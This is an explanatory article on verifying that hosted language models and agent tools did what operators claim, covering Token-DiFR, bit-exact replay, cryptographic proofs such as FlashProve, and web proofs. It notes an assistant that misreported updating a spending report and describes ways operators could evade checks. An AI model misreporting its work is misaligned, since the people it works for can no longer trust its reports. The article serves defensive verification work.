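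The main cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every result. Then the order of an addition matters:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first sum, each 0.4 disappears when the computer rounds 100.4 to 100. In the second, the two small numbers make 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU keeps more digits, but it adds thousands of numbers at a time, splitting them among many small processors. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many customers' requests the machine is handling together. The rounding errors are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. Everything it writes afterwards may be different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different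 replies.

### Token-DiFR: checking each token against the seed

Most services add some randomness when choosing each token, so they don't always choose the most likely one. The software generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues use this in Token-DiFR to check replies despite the rounding errors.

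For each possible next token *i*, the model computes a score *ℓ*ᵢ. The serving software multiplies a random number *g*ᵢ by the temperature *T*, adds it to the score and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

To check a reply, the verifier gives the whole text to its own copy of the model. The copy can compute the scores for all positions at once, so this is often three to five times faster than writing the reply. The verifier adds the same random numbers and measures how far the operator's token falls short of its own choice:

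gap = *z*(verifier's choice) − *z*(operator's token)

If the provider and the verifier chose the same token, the gap between the two tokens' scores is zero. If they differ only because of rounding, the two tokens were nearly tied and the gap is small. A different model produces more and larger gaps. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the gaps over many tokens.

In tests with honest operators, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detecting a smaller change, 8-bit compression of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one Qwen model on a different type of GPU, the standard version of Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a temperature of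 1.1 instead of 1.0.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to fool the test by adjusting the quantised model's temperature until the average likelihood of its tokens returned to normal. A simpler method that checks this average then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still worked, because the seed leaves the operator with almost no choice of tokens.

The operator does no extra computing, but it has to accept the caller's seed and disclose how it picks tokens. Callers can avoid these requirements by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, but an operator could then run the proper model only for those requests. If the operator supports seeds, the caller can check ordinary replies after receiving them, and the operator can't know in advance which ones the caller will check.

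The caller also needs the right weights, which can be hard to identify even for open models. An operator may advertise a 4-bit version when several exist, made by different people with different settings. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models. None recorded the software environment in full, so an outsider couldn't confirm from the published information that a file came from the original weights. After filling in two missing details for four collections, the researchers reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The caller and operator should therefore agree on the hash of a specific file.

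Outsiders can't re-run a model whose weights are secret, but an auditor can check one if the operator cooperates. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train each model to favour a secret set of words when it summarises its reasoning. An auditor who knows the set can count those words in the summary. The count only helps verify which model wrote the summary, so an operator could have the advertised model write it and a cheaper one write the answer.

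### TOPLOC and activation fingerprints

When a hosted model and the verifier's copy write the same token, their activations, the intermediate numbers each computes, give further evidence of how the hosted model produced it. In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the operator records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions, and sends them in compressed form. The verifier runs the reply through its own copy and compares the numbers, allowing for rounding.

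Karvonen and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, say that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantisation because it uses one fixed threshold for all models. In their comparison, TOPLOC detected 4-bit quantisation from only a few tokens once they set the threshold separately for each model.

Activation-DiFR compresses all the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. It detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and sent 25 to 75% less data than existing methods. In the hardest comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

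Neither method shows that the advertised model wrote the text. An operator can write any text, run the advertised model over it and send valid activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves no money, because the operator still has to run the expensive advertised model. But by their own figures, reading a text is often three to five times faster than writing it, so an operator could probably still save money by drafting replies with a cheaper model and using the advertised one only to read them.

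### Replaying a reply bit for bit

Statistical tests have to tolerate some differences, and a careful cheater can hide within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the tolerance is often unnecessary. Rounding errors are usually determined by the set-up, even though they look random. Cankaya ran the same inputs repeatedly on unmodified serving software and got identical numbers each time, as long as the conditions stayed the same.

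To make an exact replay possible, the operator must record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, including their quantisation
- how it divides the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- how many requests the machine processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it usually takes one extra number per step. The content of the other requests made no difference in the tests, so a verifier shouldn't need to see other customers' data. The operator can store a hash of a few numbers from the end of the computation instead of all the intermediate results, because almost any earlier change would alter the hash.

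The verifier can use the same type of GPU or imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs. In one test, all 71 million intermediate values it computed for a small Qwen model matched the GPU's.

The imitation doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs matched, except those of Kimi K2 Thinking, whose software lets parallel processors add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya tested only Nvidia hardware.

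### Verde: settling a dispute between two operators

In refereed delegation, a caller who doesn't want to run a large model can pay two companies to do the same job. If one company reads a supplier's bill as €1,200 and the other reads it as €12,000, a referee finds out which made a mistake without repeating the whole computation.

If each reply took 600 steps, the referee can ask both companies for a hash of their work as it stood after step 300. If the hashes match, the first disagreement came after that step; otherwise, it came at or before it. The referee keeps halving the range this way and finds the first disputed step in about ten questions. *Verde* (2025) adapts this idea to language models and narrows the dispute further, to one operation within the step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Both companies agree on that operation's inputs, so the referee only has to compute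 it once to see who is right.

This gives the correct result if at least one of the companies is honest. When all the companies agree, they share the honest company's answer, and when they disagree, the honest company wins the dispute. If they all cheat in the same way, for example by secretly renting the same cheap model from another company, there is no dispute and the caller accepts a wrong answer.

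Rounding differences between GPUs would cause false disputes between honest companies. Verde therefore includes RepOps, a library that makes common operations, including all those needed for the Llama models, give identical results on different hardware. Running everything twice takes at least double the compute, and *Verde* puts the total, including RepOps, at less than ten times that of a single ordinary run.

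### EigenAI: re-running only when someone objects

EigenAI also relies on repeating the computation exactly, but normally runs each request only once. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator deposits money, runs the model, and publishes a signed receipt with an encrypted copy of the request and reply. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee then re-runs the request inside TEEs. If fewer than two thirds of its members get the operator's exact reply, the operator loses its deposit.

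To make the replies identical, EigenAI fixes the software versions, seed and GPU type, and uses its own code for the main calculations. That code runs at 95 to 98% of normal speed. All 10,000 test runs on Nvidia's H100 matched, even on different machines. No runs matched between an H100 and an older A100, so everyone involved in a dispute must use the same type of GPU.

One honest re-run is enough to detect a false reply. Punishing the operator requires a committee vote, which assumes that honest members deposited at least two thirds of the committee's money. Verde doesn't use a vote, but its callers pay for at least two runs every time.

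Even rare challenges make it unprofitable for an operator to cheat to cut costs, if the deposit is large enough. But the published records are encrypted, so strangers can't spot suspicious replies, and challenges have to come from the customer or from random audits. The committee decrypts the request inside its TEEs, so someone who can extract secrets from a TEE might also read the customer's data.

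### How many replies to check

Checking every reply would cost about as much as running the model oneself, so most callers would check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the replies is false and every check gives a certain answer, the chance of finding at least one false reply in *k* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If 10% of the replies are false, each check has a 90% chance of picking a good one. The chance that 29 checks all pick good ones is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so the caller has about a 95% chance of finding a false reply. If 1% are false, the same confidence takes 299 checks. In Cankaya's example, 0.1% are false, and 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one. These numbers are the same for ten thousand replies as for ten billion, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Cankaya estimates that doing the basic arithmetic for 3,200 checks in a day would take three large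 server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate a GPU's rounding.

Real tests need more checks because a single reply is seldom conclusive. If a test recognises only 30% of false replies, and 10% of the replies are false, each check has a 3% chance of finding one, and the caller needs 99 checks instead of 29. Tests also wrongly flag honest operators. If that happens in 3% of checks, an honest operator has a 59% chance of failing at least one of 29, so the caller has to look for more failures than false alarms alone would produce. This helps explain why *API-TAIL* needed a few hundred requests to detect 10% substitution.

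Random checks would probably miss an operator that changes the amount on a single large bill. For a bill that size, the caller should re-run that reply or ask for a cryptographic proof of the computation.

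## Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly

When a single reply carries a large bill, the caller needs to know whether the operator computed that reply correctly, rather than how often it cheats overall. A cryptographic proof, which is a file the operator makes along with the reply, can show that a stated model produces that reply from a stated input. The caller can check the proof without a copy of the model, a second operator or special hardware. But making the proof takes far more computing than writing the reply, and most research in this field tries to reduce the computation needed.

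### Freivalds' test

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and in 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the result of such a multiplication.

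Suppose the caller asks for the product of *A* and *B*, and the operator returns *C*. A semicolon starts a new row:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *C* = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To find this out without repeating the multiplication, the caller picks a random list of two numbers, *r*, and multiplies both sides by it. If *C* is correct, *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. With *r* = (1, 1):

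1. *B* × *r* = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
2. *A* × (11, 15) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)
3. *C* × *r* = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The results differ, so *C* is wrong. The test would have missed this error with *r* = (1, 0), because the zero cancels the column with the wrong entry and both sides come to (19, 43). If the caller picks each number in *r* at random from 0 to 999, the chance of missing the error is one in 1,000. The chance is no higher for any other wrong table, because once the other numbers in *r* are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry can make the errors in its row cancel out. Two independent tests reduce the chance to at most one in a million.

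Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and columns in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications, while the test takes 3*n*². When *n* is 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million.

The caller must not reveal *r* until the operator has returned *C*, or the operator could choose errors that cancel out. In all the methods below, the answer also comes before the random challenge.

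Freivalds' test alone can't check a hosted model's computation. The caller would need the model's weights and all its intermediate results, and some of the model's steps aren't matrix products.

### Sumcheck

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the resources needed to generate proofs, describes three building blocks that close these gaps: sumcheck, commitments and lookups.

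Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, and sumcheck lets a caller check a long sum by looking at a single value. Suppose the operator claims that the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 9 add up to 19. Call them *f*(0, 0), *f*(0, 1), *f*(1, 0) and *f*(1, 1). One formula produces all four:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 2 + 3*x* + *y* + 3*xy*

The formula also gives values for other *x* and *y*, which the caller can use for random checks:

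1. The operator sends *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = 5 + 9*x*. The caller checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
2. The caller picks a random *x*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 41.
3. The operator sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(4, *y*) = 14 + 13*y*. The caller checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 14 + 27 = 41.
4. The caller picks a random *y*, say 3, and computes *h*(3) = 53.
5. The caller checks that *f*(4, 3) is also 53.

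If the operator had claimed a total of 20, it would have had to send a false line in step 1, such as 5 + 10*x*. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* the false line almost always gives a wrong value. At *x* = 4 it gives 45 instead of 41. The operator then needs another false line that adds up to 45, and in step 5 the caller finds that the final value doesn't match *f*.

This saves nothing with four numbers, but a sum of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds. Real systems choose *x* and *y* from so many values that a cheating operator has practically no chance of a lucky guess. They also use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12. This avoids rounding errors, but the operator usually has to convert the model to whole numbers first.

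### From one sum to a whole model

In step 5 the caller needs *f*(4, 3), and for a real model that value depends on millions of weights the caller doesn't have. The operator therefore commits to the weights and intermediate results before it learns the random numbers. These systems use commitments that let the operator later reveal the value of *f* at one point and prove that it fits the commitment, without sending the rest. The weights stay the same between requests, so the operator has to commit to them only once.

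Some systems build these commitments from elliptic curves, and others from hashes in a Merkle tree. On one block of a language model, Xia and colleagues found that the hash-based version made the proof about seven times larger but cut proving time by a third, although the two versions also used different number systems. Hash-based commitments should also resist quantum computers, which could break those based on elliptic curves.

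The software covers a whole model by working backwards from the reply. One sumcheck reduces a claim about the last layer to a claim about a single random point in the layer before it. The next sumcheck reduces that claim to one about a point in the preceding layer, and so on back to the input, which the caller knows.

Between matrix products, models apply functions that are awkward to write as sums and products, such as GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The operator and caller instead agree on a table of each function's inputs and outputs, and the operator proves that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. The average error for GELU was 0.026%, and the effect on how well the models predicted text was too small to measure.

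Most operators can't exchange messages with every caller during a proof, so the proving software computes each random number as a hash of everything sent so far. The operator can't know the number until it has fixed its earlier messages, and anyone can check the finished proof later. But a dishonest operator can change its messages slightly and retry until it gets a number that lets a false proof pass, so each attempt must have only a tiny chance of success.

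### What zero knowledge adds

The messages in a proof can reveal something about the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, the software hides these messages behind random numbers, so the caller learns only that the statement is true, and the operator can keep the weights and intermediate results private. The caller's prompt is not private, because, as Wang notes, the operator still reads it to run the model.

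A model's weights also have to stay secret over many proofs. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) points out that hash-based systems may reveal the values at a few positions of the same encoded weights in each proof, and that someone who collects enough proofs can reconstruct the weights. Song avoids this by keeping those values hidden and proving, inside the main proof, that they fit the commitment.

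### From 803 seconds to 110 tokens a second

The table lists published speeds for making proofs. The figures up to Attestable's come from Xia and colleagues.

| System | Year | Model | Hardware | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | Server without a GPU | 174 tokens a minute |
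| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server without a GPU | 86 tokens a minute |
| zkAgent | 2026 | GPT-2 | Server without a GPU | About 200 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One Nvidia H100 | 53 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One Nvidia H100 and 24 processor cores | 110 tokens a second |

zkLLM's 803 seconds cover one pass over a text, from which a model gets only one new token. A reply of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes, and proving them separately at that speed would take 22 hours. DeepProve and zkAgent avoid this by waiting until the reply is finished and proving the whole sequence at once.

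The speeds aren't directly comparable, because the models and machines differ so much. Xia and colleagues re-ran two of the systems. DeepProve proved 57 tokens a minute with Gemma 3, compared with the 64 its developers had reported for that setting. For zkLLM, the researchers timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers, nearly twice the published time for the larger model. They used a rewritten version of the code and a slower type of A100. DeepProve also needed a lot of memory, using 260 gigabytes of system memory on top of the GPU's own to prove 1,024 tokens of the tiny Gemma 3 model.

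Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The software also has to account for every intermediate result, and there can be far more of these than weights. This work takes longer as the text gets longer, but the time needed to open the commitment to the weights barely increases. In proofs of training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model, it stayed at about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048.

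Three mathematicians founded the Israeli company Attestable in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. Its technical post, which noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes at length, gives a speed of 53 tokens a second for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest its system can handle. The whole sequence would therefore take about five minutes. A proof is 4 to 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in under 0.7 seconds. The proof covers a version of Gemma whose matrix products use 8-bit whole numbers. By 12 August, Attestable hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests, so a caller couldn't yet judge how hard its proofs would be to forge.

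Anthropic released FlashProve as open source in November with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way for customers to detect a routing service that swaps models, or an attacker who tampers with the text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the operator spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which is enough for roughly 16 million requests. It also reports that the caller downloads this 6.5-megabyte commitment once, then a proof of about 19 megabytes for each request of 1,024 tokens.

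Proving a request of that length takes an average of nine seconds, at 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof takes longer, about 21 seconds on one processor thread or 17 seconds on 24 threads, but the caller can do it without a GPU or the model's 400 billion weights.

The main drawback is lost capacity. Without proofs, the same model on eight H100s handled about 72 times as many tokens per GPU, and 94 times as many at the heaviest load tested. If reading a supplier's bill costs an operator a tenth of a cent, the proof would cost around seven cents. That is a small price to protect a €12,000 payment, but few callers would pay it for every reply.

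### Which model a proof covers

A proof links a reply to a commitment, so the caller also needs to know which model the operator committed to. If the weights are public, an outsider can compute the commitment from them and compare it with the operator's. If the weights are secret, an outside evaluator can test the committed model, and customers can then check that the proofs for their replies use the same commitment. This would solve a problem Pogorelec describes, in which evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

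The commitment doesn't show that the model is good. Xia and colleagues mention a "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider builds a model with the advertised design and number of weights but chooses the weights so that the computation reduces to that of a much smaller model. The proofs are all valid because the operator did run the model it committed to. Only testing the answers or inspecting the weights would reveal the attack.

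Errors in the code can also break the link between a proof and its model. When Xia and colleagues changed only the weight values in the rewritten zkLLM code, the proof still passed, because that code didn't tie the values to the claim. FlashProve's developers tried to rule out such mistakes with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They used it to prove that their protocol is sound and that a slow verifier they wrote is correct. The slow verifier agreed with the fast one on every test proof. They still warn that their paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match exactly, and that somebody has to compare them by hand.

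### Checking random paths through a model

One way to reduce the overhead is to check only a small part of each computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator uses a Merkle tree to commit to every intermediate number in the model, then reveals a few that the caller picks at random.

Each number *a*ⱼ in a simple neural network comes from numbers in the layer before it. The model multiplies these by weights, adds them up and applies a function *φ*:

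*a*ⱼ = *φ*(*w*₁ⱼ*a*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*a*₂ + …)

The caller checks this equation first for a random number in the output, then for one of the numbers that fed into it, and so on back to the input. The operator can invent intermediate numbers, but it can't change the input, which the caller supplied. The researchers found that checking just one number picked from anywhere in the model works poorly, because the intermediate numbers of two models often differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass.

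Full proofs rely only on cryptographic assumptions, but this protocol also assumes that two models with clearly different answers have different intermediate numbers along most such paths. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, a path check never passed when the models behaved very differently. The researchers also tried and failed to forge the intermediate numbers in several ways, such as adjusting them step by step to satisfy the equations. They conjecture that forging is hard in general but haven't proved it.

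Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proofs are somewhat larger. The method isn't zero-knowledge, because the caller sees some of the model's numbers. Its guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the advertised model. An 8-bit version of the same model gives almost the same answers, so the guarantee may not cover that substitution, which is one of the most tempting ways to save money.

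Wang suggests keeping full proofs but having the auditor check only some layers, starting with those where errors would affect the output most. By Wang's measure of each layer's sensitivity, checking half the layers, chosen this way, covered 62 to 86% of the total in three models, compared with 51 to 79% for a random half. An operator that knows which layers the auditor skips can cheat in those, so full assurance still requires checking every layer.

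### FlashProve-Next: proving a sample of the work

Full proofs usually cover a whole-number version of a model, while most services run it with fractions and rounding. On a long text, or when two tokens are almost tied, the two versions may choose different words. An honest operator then can't prove the reply it sent. FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, covers what the service really computed:

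1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens.
2. The service answers the request as usual, while extra software records the numbers that pass from one block of the computation to the next.
3. The operator commits to this record.
4. A hash that covers the record and the reply selects random samples. More expensive blocks are more likely to come up.
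5. The operator proves that each sampled block's output follows from its input, apart from small differences that rounding could cause.

Song tested the rounding limits on nearly four million pieces of honest computation from five models, and none failed. Because the commitment includes the hidden instructions, the operator can't secretly tell the model to reason less. The audit of resellers raised the suspicion that some services had done this but could not confirm it.

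The samples come from three pools: work on the input, work on the reply, and the choice of each token. By default, a proof fails only if at least half of a pool is bad. An operator could therefore skip just under half of the committed computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every request and still pass.

The number of samples follows from this threshold. If a share *s* of a pool is bad, *k* samples all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. Song assumes that a dishonest operator can try up to 2⁶⁴ times over the life of the service, and allows it a total chance of success of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Half of that is set aside for other ways the proof could fail:

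2⁶⁴ × (1 − *s*)*ᵏ* ≤ 2⁻⁴¹

With *s* = 0.5, this gives *k* = 105, or 315 samples for the three pools. Earlier, 29 random checks were enough to detect a 10% rate of cheating with 95% confidence. Song's system needs 691 samples per pool for the same rate, mostly because the operator can see which samples the hash selects and start again if it doesn't like them. If someone else supplies the random numbers and the caller accepts a failure chance of about one in a million, 153 samples in total are enough at the default threshold.

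| Share of bad work that can always pass | Samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money affect most of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong, and in a test that quantised every matrix product, 68% of the computation was wrong even by the more lenient of two counts. An operator that mixed two models to stay below the threshold would have to keep both in memory.

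That argument covers an operator that wants to save money, but not one that wants to change a payment. Changing €1,200 to €12,000 takes only a few tokens, far below even the strictest threshold in the table. Song excludes such small changes from the system's guarantees, so a caller worried about one large bill still needs a full proof or a re-run.

A larger gap in the system is that an operator could blank out the early part of a long prompt after the first few layers, so that later calculations on it are trivial but still consistent. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could avoid about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counted as bad. Nobody has measured how much the replies would suffer. Song considers the trick exotic, because its only purpose would be to fool this particular check, and doesn't try to prevent it.

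Proofs are still slow even with sampling. Proving one response from Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds with 153 samples on an Nvidia RTX 6000D. Song also hasn't finished the argument that this faster version of the system is zero-knowledge. FlashProve proves every step of a model hundreds of times larger in much less time per request, though on a more powerful GPU. Song's approach could still be useful for large models, because the operator proves a fixed number of samples however many layers the model has.

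### Proving ordinary tool code

Most tools are ordinary programs, and writing a special proof system for each one would take too long. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, such as RISC Zero or SP1, can prove that a program ran correctly, as long as the program runs on a simple imaginary processor. The developer compiles the tool for this processor, and the operator runs it and records every step, including each value the program reads or writes. The proof shows that every step followed the processor's rules and that each value read from memory was the last one written there. To check the result, the caller needs only the proof, the output and the hash of a program that somebody has reviewed.

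This gives the caller the same link to reviewed code as hardware attestation, without having to trust a chip maker or the owner of the machine, but it takes much more computation. Anchuri and colleagues, citing work from 2022, put the overhead of proving a computation at 1,000 times or more. At 1,000 times, a millisecond of ordinary computing takes a second to prove, and a minute takes nearly 17 hours. FlashProve's figure of 72 doesn't carry over well to general programs, because sumcheck suits large matrix products much better than it suits a long list of small, varied instructions.

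Many tools do so little computing that even a large overhead might be acceptable. Converting an invoice from dollars to euros takes a few multiplications, and the tool probably spends most of its time waiting for other companies' servers.

Specialised proof systems can need less computation for common tasks. In November 2026, the company Space and Time launched a service built on Proof of SQL, which proves that database calculations were done correctly. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Space and Time Launches AI Data Verification Platform* that agents can use the service to verify results from private business data without seeing the records. For example, an agent could ask a supplier's database for the total of all unpaid invoices and check the sum without learning who owes what.

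### Inputs and effects outside the proof

A proof, like an attestation, covers only what the program did with the data it received, so a total can have a valid proof and still be wrong. If the supplier left an invoice out of its database, the sum will be correct only for the remaining invoices. Song also leaves the truth of tool results outside the scope of FlashProve-Next, so a proof of a model's reply can be valid even if a tool falsely returned "sent" to the model.

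Signed inputs can help. If a bank signs its daily exchange rates, a currency converter can check the signature and the date as part of the proved computation. The caller then has to trust the bank for the rate instead of the tool's operator.

A model's mistakes are also part of the computation. If the advertised model misreads €1,200 as €12,000, an honest operator can prove that the model produced that reading.

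The operator of an email tool could prove that the reviewed program wrote one message with invoice 4021 attached and Alice as the only recipient. But a virtual machine can't send email, so the proof, like an attestation, doesn't cover what happens to the message afterwards.

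## Confirming the outcome when work passes through several companies

To learn whether Alice got the invoice, the firm has to look outside the tool server, for example by asking Alice. It can check a payment in its bank account and a parcel in the carrier's tracking record. These checks need no help from the server's operator, and they catch honest errors as well as lies. They get harder when the record is in somebody else's account, or when the operator passed the work to companies the firm has never dealt with.

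### Reading the result back

Suppose the firm's agent uses a payment tool to send a supplier €3,000, and the tool replies "paid". The firm's software can confirm this in four steps:

1. Before the call, it writes down the payee, the account number, the amount and a reference that it has never used before.
2. After the call, it logs in to the firm's bank with a credential that the payment tool doesn't have, and downloads the recent transactions.
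3. It searches for the reference and compares the other details.
4. If the payment is still pending, it looks again later, because a bank can reject a pending payment.

There should be exactly one matching payment. If there are two, somebody probably repeated the call. If there are none, the tool may have failed or the bank may be slow. A payment with the right amount but the wrong account number is the most worrying result, because the money may have gone to a thief. In the Agentic AI Foundation's test, a server reported a payment it had never settled, and checking the payment ledger would have exposed the false reply.

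Confirming the outcome requires a channel that the tool's operator does not control. Many servers offer a second tool that reports the status of an earlier action, but the same operator controls both tools. An email tool with full access to a mailbox could also delete the notice of a failed delivery. NABAOS uses a separate channel when it fetches the web pages that a remote agent cites.

Even an independent record may not confirm the result the owner wants. The firm's bank can show that money left the account, but only the supplier can confirm that it arrived. An email provider's log can show that Alice's mail system accepted the invoice, but the invoice may still be in her spam folder.

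Comparing records by hand is slow, and an agent shouldn't check its own work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, which uses language models to check a personal assistant's finished tasks. It examines the log of the assistant's actions and the final state of the user's files and accounts. In one example, the assistant said it had updated a spending report. The report put the month's Amazon purchases at $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved came to $1,832.48. SAURON accepts such a finding only after a separate check against the original source.

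The researchers made 637 pairs of task records, each with one faulty and one clean version. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. At those rates, if one task in 100 went wrong, about two thirds of SAURON's alarms would be false. On another set of 100 tasks, checking cost about $3 per task, which is reasonable for a €3,000 payment but not for every email. The tasks also ran in a simulated environment that SAURON could search freely, whereas a real caller can search only the records it has a right to see.

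### Proving what a website returned

Suppose a manufacturer buys steel brackets from a supplier, who books a carrier to deliver them. The booking appears only in the supplier's account on the carrier's website, which the manufacturer can't log in to. The supplier could easily fake a screenshot. A saved copy of the supplier's TLS connection wouldn't prove the booking either, because the supplier holds the keys and could have forged the copy.

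A web proof gets around this by involving a second party in the connection while it is happening. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this method in DECO, an early design that Chainlink has since turned into a product, and in TLSNotary, free software from the Ethereum Foundation. The two parties set up the connection together so that neither has the whole key. In simplified form, the key *k* is

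*k* = *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂

where the supplier holds *k*₁, the buyer holds *k*₂, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. If *k*₁ is 0110 and *k*₂ is 1100, then *k* is 1010. Someone who knows only *k*₁ has learned nothing about *k*, because every value of *k* is still possible. The proof then works like this:

1. The supplier's software connects to the carrier's website, and the buyer's software helps to set up the encryption.
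2. The two programs encrypt the supplier's request together, using a multi-party computation (MPC), a method that lets each side use its half of the key without showing it to the other.
3. The website sends back the booking page, as it would to any customer.
4. The supplier's software commits to the encrypted page before it learns the rest of the key.
5. It decrypts the page and shows the buyer selected parts, such as the booking number and destination. A zero-knowledge proof shows that these parts match the page it committed to.

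The supplier couldn't have encrypted a false page without the buyer's half of the key, so the page must have come from the website. The buyer never sees the supplier's password or the rest of the page, and the carrier doesn't have to change anything.

The result convinces only the party that took part, because an outsider can't rule out that the buyer and supplier invented the page together. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that if the buyer is offline, or an auditor wants to check the booking later, a third party called a notary has to take the buyer's place. The notary signs a statement about the connection without seeing its contents. Anyone can then check the signature, but they have to trust that the notary didn't collude with the supplier. A buyer can ask for statements from several independent notaries, so that a dishonest supplier would have to corrupt most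 of them.

Even an honest notary can't tell whether the website's information is correct. The supplier also chooses which page to prove and when, so it could prove a genuine booking at 10:00 and cancel it at 10:05. If the buyer can look up the shipment on the carrier's public tracking page, doing so is simpler and gives newer information.

### What web proofs cost

The joint encryption makes the connection much slower, so in 2026 TLSNotary added a faster method called proxy mode (*Introducing Proxy Mode*, 2026). The supplier has the whole key, but its traffic passes through the buyer's computer, which records the encrypted data. Afterwards the supplier proves that the recorded data belong to a genuine connection. The buyer has to trust that its computer exchanged data with the real carrier, so an attacker who can divert internet traffic between them could help the supplier fake a page. Some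 websites also block connections from data centres, where the buyer's software may be running.

The table gives average times from TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) for a small request and a reply of two kilobytes, on simulated connections.

| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

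MPC mode is slow on home connections mainly because the prover has to upload about 30 megabytes before the connection starts. At 5 megabits per second, this takes around 52 seconds.

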